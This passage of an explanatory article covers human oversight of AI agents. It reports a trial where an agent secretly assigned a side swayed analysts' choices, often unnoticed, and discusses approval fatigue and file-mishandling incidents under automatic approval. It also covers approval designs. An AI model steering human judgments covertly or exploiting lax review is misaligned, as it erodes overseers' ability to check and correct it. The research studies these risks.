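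| Which farms to assess | All members | Only enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

The second and most technical decision is whether to compare the farms' productivity, adjusting for differences between them, or to compare the change in productivity on farms that joined with the change on those that didn't. The second method is called difference-in-differences.

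For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side.

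The strength of the design is that coin flips decided which side the agent took, so any tendency for analysts to agree with it more than 50 percent of the time must come from its influence. If an analyst and an ordinary agent both choose yield per hectare, they may have reached that choice independently.

### What the analysts chose

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86 percent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues also report this result as an effect of 72 percentage points, meaning that analysts were that much more likely to choose an option when the agent took that side.

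The two figures fit together as follows. Suppose that in 28 of every 100 decisions the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever side the agent took. The coin flip puts the agent on the analyst's side in half of these, which gives 14 agreements. In the other 72 decisions, the analyst goes whichever way the agent does. That makes 86 agreements in total, so the agent determined somewhat fewer choices than the headline figure suggests. (The calculation assumes that nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent.)

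The agent's side had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, at 17 points, and this was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from that p-value, is roughly −1 to 35 points, so the effect could be close to zero or quite large. The agent's side also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this too could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

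The agent could still influence the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. Once an analyst has chosen the measure, the method, the farms and the weights, the estimate is largely settled, and the board's threshold then suggests what to recommend. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations just from the sides assigned to the agent on those four decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. With 50 analysts, that is a difference of only about ten correct predictions, so the 82 percent is less certain than the 86 percent.

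### Misuse without a wrong answer

Misuse, in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, depends on how well the automation performs. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual way of studying over-reliance therefore assumes that each decision has a known right answer. In their trial both options were defensible, so nobody can calculate how often the analysts were right to follow the agent.

For example, suppose the advice service persuades farmers to use twice as much fertiliser. Yield per hectare might rise while yield per dollar falls. Which measure a cooperative should care about depends on whether it wants to grow more food or raise its members' earnings, and the farm data can't show which goal matters more.

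Following the agent can still be a failure even though neither measure is wrong, because the board hired an expert to make the choice or bring it to the board's attention. In most cases, a coin flip decided the matter. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. He suggests this as a practical standard, and an analyst who agrees with the agent every time can still meet it.

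In ordinary use, agents are not randomly assigned a side. That may make the problem worse, because random assignment at least pushes different teams in different directions. When the researchers ran an agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, according to KIberblick. If ten teams study the same question with the same agent, nine of them may well reach the same conclusion because they started from the same defaults, and a reader would take their agreement for independent confirmation.

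### Persuasion or deference

An analyst might follow the agent because its argument was good or because agreeing was easier. The trial can't fully separate these two reasons, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the question open.

Several results are consistent with the agent having persuaded the analysts. It argued honestly for a reasonable option, and 77 percent of the analysts later repeated its arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word. In 77 percent of decisions, the agent also gave its view before the analyst had taken a side, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had no opinion at that point. Someone without a strong preference between two defensible options does nothing wrong by accepting a sound reason for one.

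The analysts usually heard the case for only one option, because the agent seldom explained why a competent colleague might choose the other. In 39 percent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent could equally have argued for the other option, and would presumably have persuaded most of the same analysts. Finding the agent's argument convincing therefore did not make a decision well considered.

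Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent argued for the other option, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. Indifference doesn't easily explain this, because they had at least the beginnings of a view. They may have deferred to the agent, or they may have been persuaded, as a good analyst would be by a better argument. To separate these explanations, researchers could have some agents give only a preference, some a preference with reasons, and others the best case for both options. If analysts followed the bare preference almost as often as the preference with reasons, deference would be the better explanation.

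Only 15 percent of the analysts mentioned the agent in any of their explanations, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who reads such an explanation therefore can't tell how much of the judgment behind it was the analyst's own. The figures don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence, as some reports claim. People asked to justify a statistical method normally give the reason for it, not the name of whoever suggested it, and people persuaded by a colleague would probably do the same.

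Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably protect the analysts from the agent's influence, according to IT之家. But with only 50 people, the trial could have missed moderate differences between analysts.

### Fewer errors in less time

The agent was also useful. IT之家 reports that 55 percent of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or coding, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The coin flips decided which side the agent took, not who had an agent, so the two sets of analyses may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap in errors is very large, and an organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence might get more analyses with serious flaws.

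*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a less favourable result from a smaller study, in which 20 professionals used an agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and check the agent's work. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the weaker ones may simply have delegated more.

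The October trial has several acknowledged limits. The agent was told to take a side, the trial used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third of them had at most two years of experience in analysis. Someone who has worked with farm data for ten years might have firmer views on yield per hectare.

The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result. An effect of 72 points is far too large for such choices to explain, so the delay matters more for borderline results such as the 17-point one. Two of the three authors work for Anthropic, which makes the agent, although the main finding is unfavourable to the product.

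### Showing the options that the agent rejected

One remedy is to show people the choices the agent did not make. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested this with 48 novice analysts. Each participant considered two questions on which defensible analyses disagree, such as whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, they stated their belief, looked at results they understood to be from an AI, and stated their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis with an extreme result, and for the other they saw either three or nine analyses and the choices behind each.

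Participants relied less on extreme results when they could see alternatives, but they rarely thought of specific alternatives themselves when asked what they would try next. This fits the October trial, in which analysts often didn't ask what else they could have done.

The comparison favours the display, because the single analysis was always the most extreme one available, while the sets of three and nine always included the middle result. People who see the middle result will naturally end up nearer to it. An ordinary agent would not always produce the most extreme result, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller.

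The display also made the task more demanding. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, reports about 138 seconds of extra review time. Showing nine analyses was not clearly better than showing three.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest two similar changes to agents themselves, neither of which their trial tested. An agent could give the best argument for each option, or it could ask for the analyst's opinion before offering its own, which would be a form of cognitive forcing.

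### Does supervision wear down the supervisor?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond individual decisions. The way companies now build and use agents, they say, means that supervising them wears down the attention and skill that good supervision needs.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces plans, commands, intermediate results and explanations faster than anyone can read them, yet the user has to understand them well enough to approve the next step. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as *approval fatigue*. They also get less practice at the work, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators, so they become less able to spot a mistake even when they do pay attention. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use approvals as evidence of success when they train the next version, in which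 case careless approvals would reward plans that are easy to skim.

They want developers and deployers to share a burden that currently falls mostly on users. The table gives some of their proposals, with examples of how each might work for the cooperative's analysts.

| Who acts | Proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Record the user's view first | The analyst picks a productivity measure before the agent suggests one |
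| Developers | Ask a question at important moments | "What assumption does this approval rest on?" |
| Developers | Group related actions for review | The analyst checks all the data cleaning at once |
| Developers | Automate checks that need no judgment | Software confirms that no farm appears twice |
| Deployers | Keep skills in use | The analyst does one project in five without AI |
| Deployers | Schedule breaks and rotate tasks | Nobody reviews agents' work all day |
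| Deployers | Reward careful review | Managers drop targets for the number of reports |

Organisations could also measure supervision directly. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or if they don't rise when the work becomes more complex, people may have stopped checking. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many a reviewer catches. Planted errors could make users trust the agent less, as Bainbridge warned, and Mitchell and colleagues add that employers could use such monitoring to judge staff. Both are good reasons to test only occasionally and to keep the results out of performance reviews.

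They also answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still running. Another is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but argue that tired people don't read them and that no interface can fix a working day with too many approvals. A third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

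Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger case for tiredness than for lasting harm. Their claim that people check less carefully as routine requests pile up is consistent with research on monitoring since the 1990s. Their evidence that supervising agents causes a permanent loss of skill comes largely from people's own reports and from studies of other uses of AI, such as writing essays. They have not tested their proposals on people supervising agents. Recording the user's view first has had mixed results with other kinds of AI advice, so a company that adopts these measures should check whether they work.

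### How often people approve

Anthropic has measured how users of Claude Code supervise it. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

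Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But users who approve every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would rise among people who turn approvals off even if they supervised no better. People who dislike the agent also tend to leave before their 750th session, so the figures may partly compare different groups of people. Nobody knows how many mistakes the users let through.

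Users may also approve an agent's actions automatically for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request contained too little information, for example by showing a command without its effect on the files. Approving a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code is in that script to run.

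Like accident reports, these can't show how risky automatic approval is overall, but they show that a request for approval can fail either because the user doesn't read it or because reading it wouldn't help.

Human attention will probably become scarcer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input.

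### Fewer approvals, in better places

The case for agents asking less often is that people could give each request more thought. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, two of them harmful, and its user has ten minutes to check them. If the agent asks about every action, the user has three seconds for each and might recognise 10 percent of the harmful ones. If software selects the ten riskiest actions, the user has a minute for each and might recognise 70 percent of the harmful ones shown. If the selection includes 90 percent of all harmful actions, the user would stop 63 percent of them (0.9 × 0.7).

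These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on the rates of recognition and on how many harmful actions the selection misses. At the same rates of recognition, the selection would have to miss about six harmful actions in seven before asking about everything became the better policy. But nobody would look at the actions it missed, and users might come to assume that an action is safe if they aren't asked about it.

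*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a May 2026 survey of approval designs, describes the alternatives now available. Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. Others run freely inside a *sandbox*, an area of the computer closed off from everything else, which limits the damage only if someone has set it up correctly. The survey found that choosing which actions need approval based on their risk was the only approach that promised both little fatigue and high security, and that no commercial product yet used it.

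One obvious time for an agent to ask for approval is before an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its public API are irreversible. Its own model classified the actions, so the true share may differ, but even at several times that rate a user could read each request properly.

A rule based on danger would not have helped the farming cooperative, though. Choosing yield per hectare deletes no files and can be reversed in a minute, yet it might decide whether hundreds of farms keep their advice service. An agent should therefore also stop at choices that could change the conclusion, and show the result under each option. Claude Code already does part of this. When it stops by itself, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases). If it recommends one approach in the same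 message, the October trial suggests that most users will choose that one.

### Reviewing as a job

Even when requests are good, someone must be willing to consider them week after week. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. The tutors read records of its conversations afterwards and gave feedback on at least five a week.

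The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and from one another, and couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. The researchers then redesigned the interface to let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the task more interesting, and share examples, which gave them a sense of working together. The researchers did not count how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so the study can't show whether happier tutors were better supervisors.

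The new interface didn't convince the tutors that their feedback mattered. They had reason to doubt it, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before using it and updated the assistant with it only once. An interface can report what happened to a reviewer's corrections only if somebody has acted on them.
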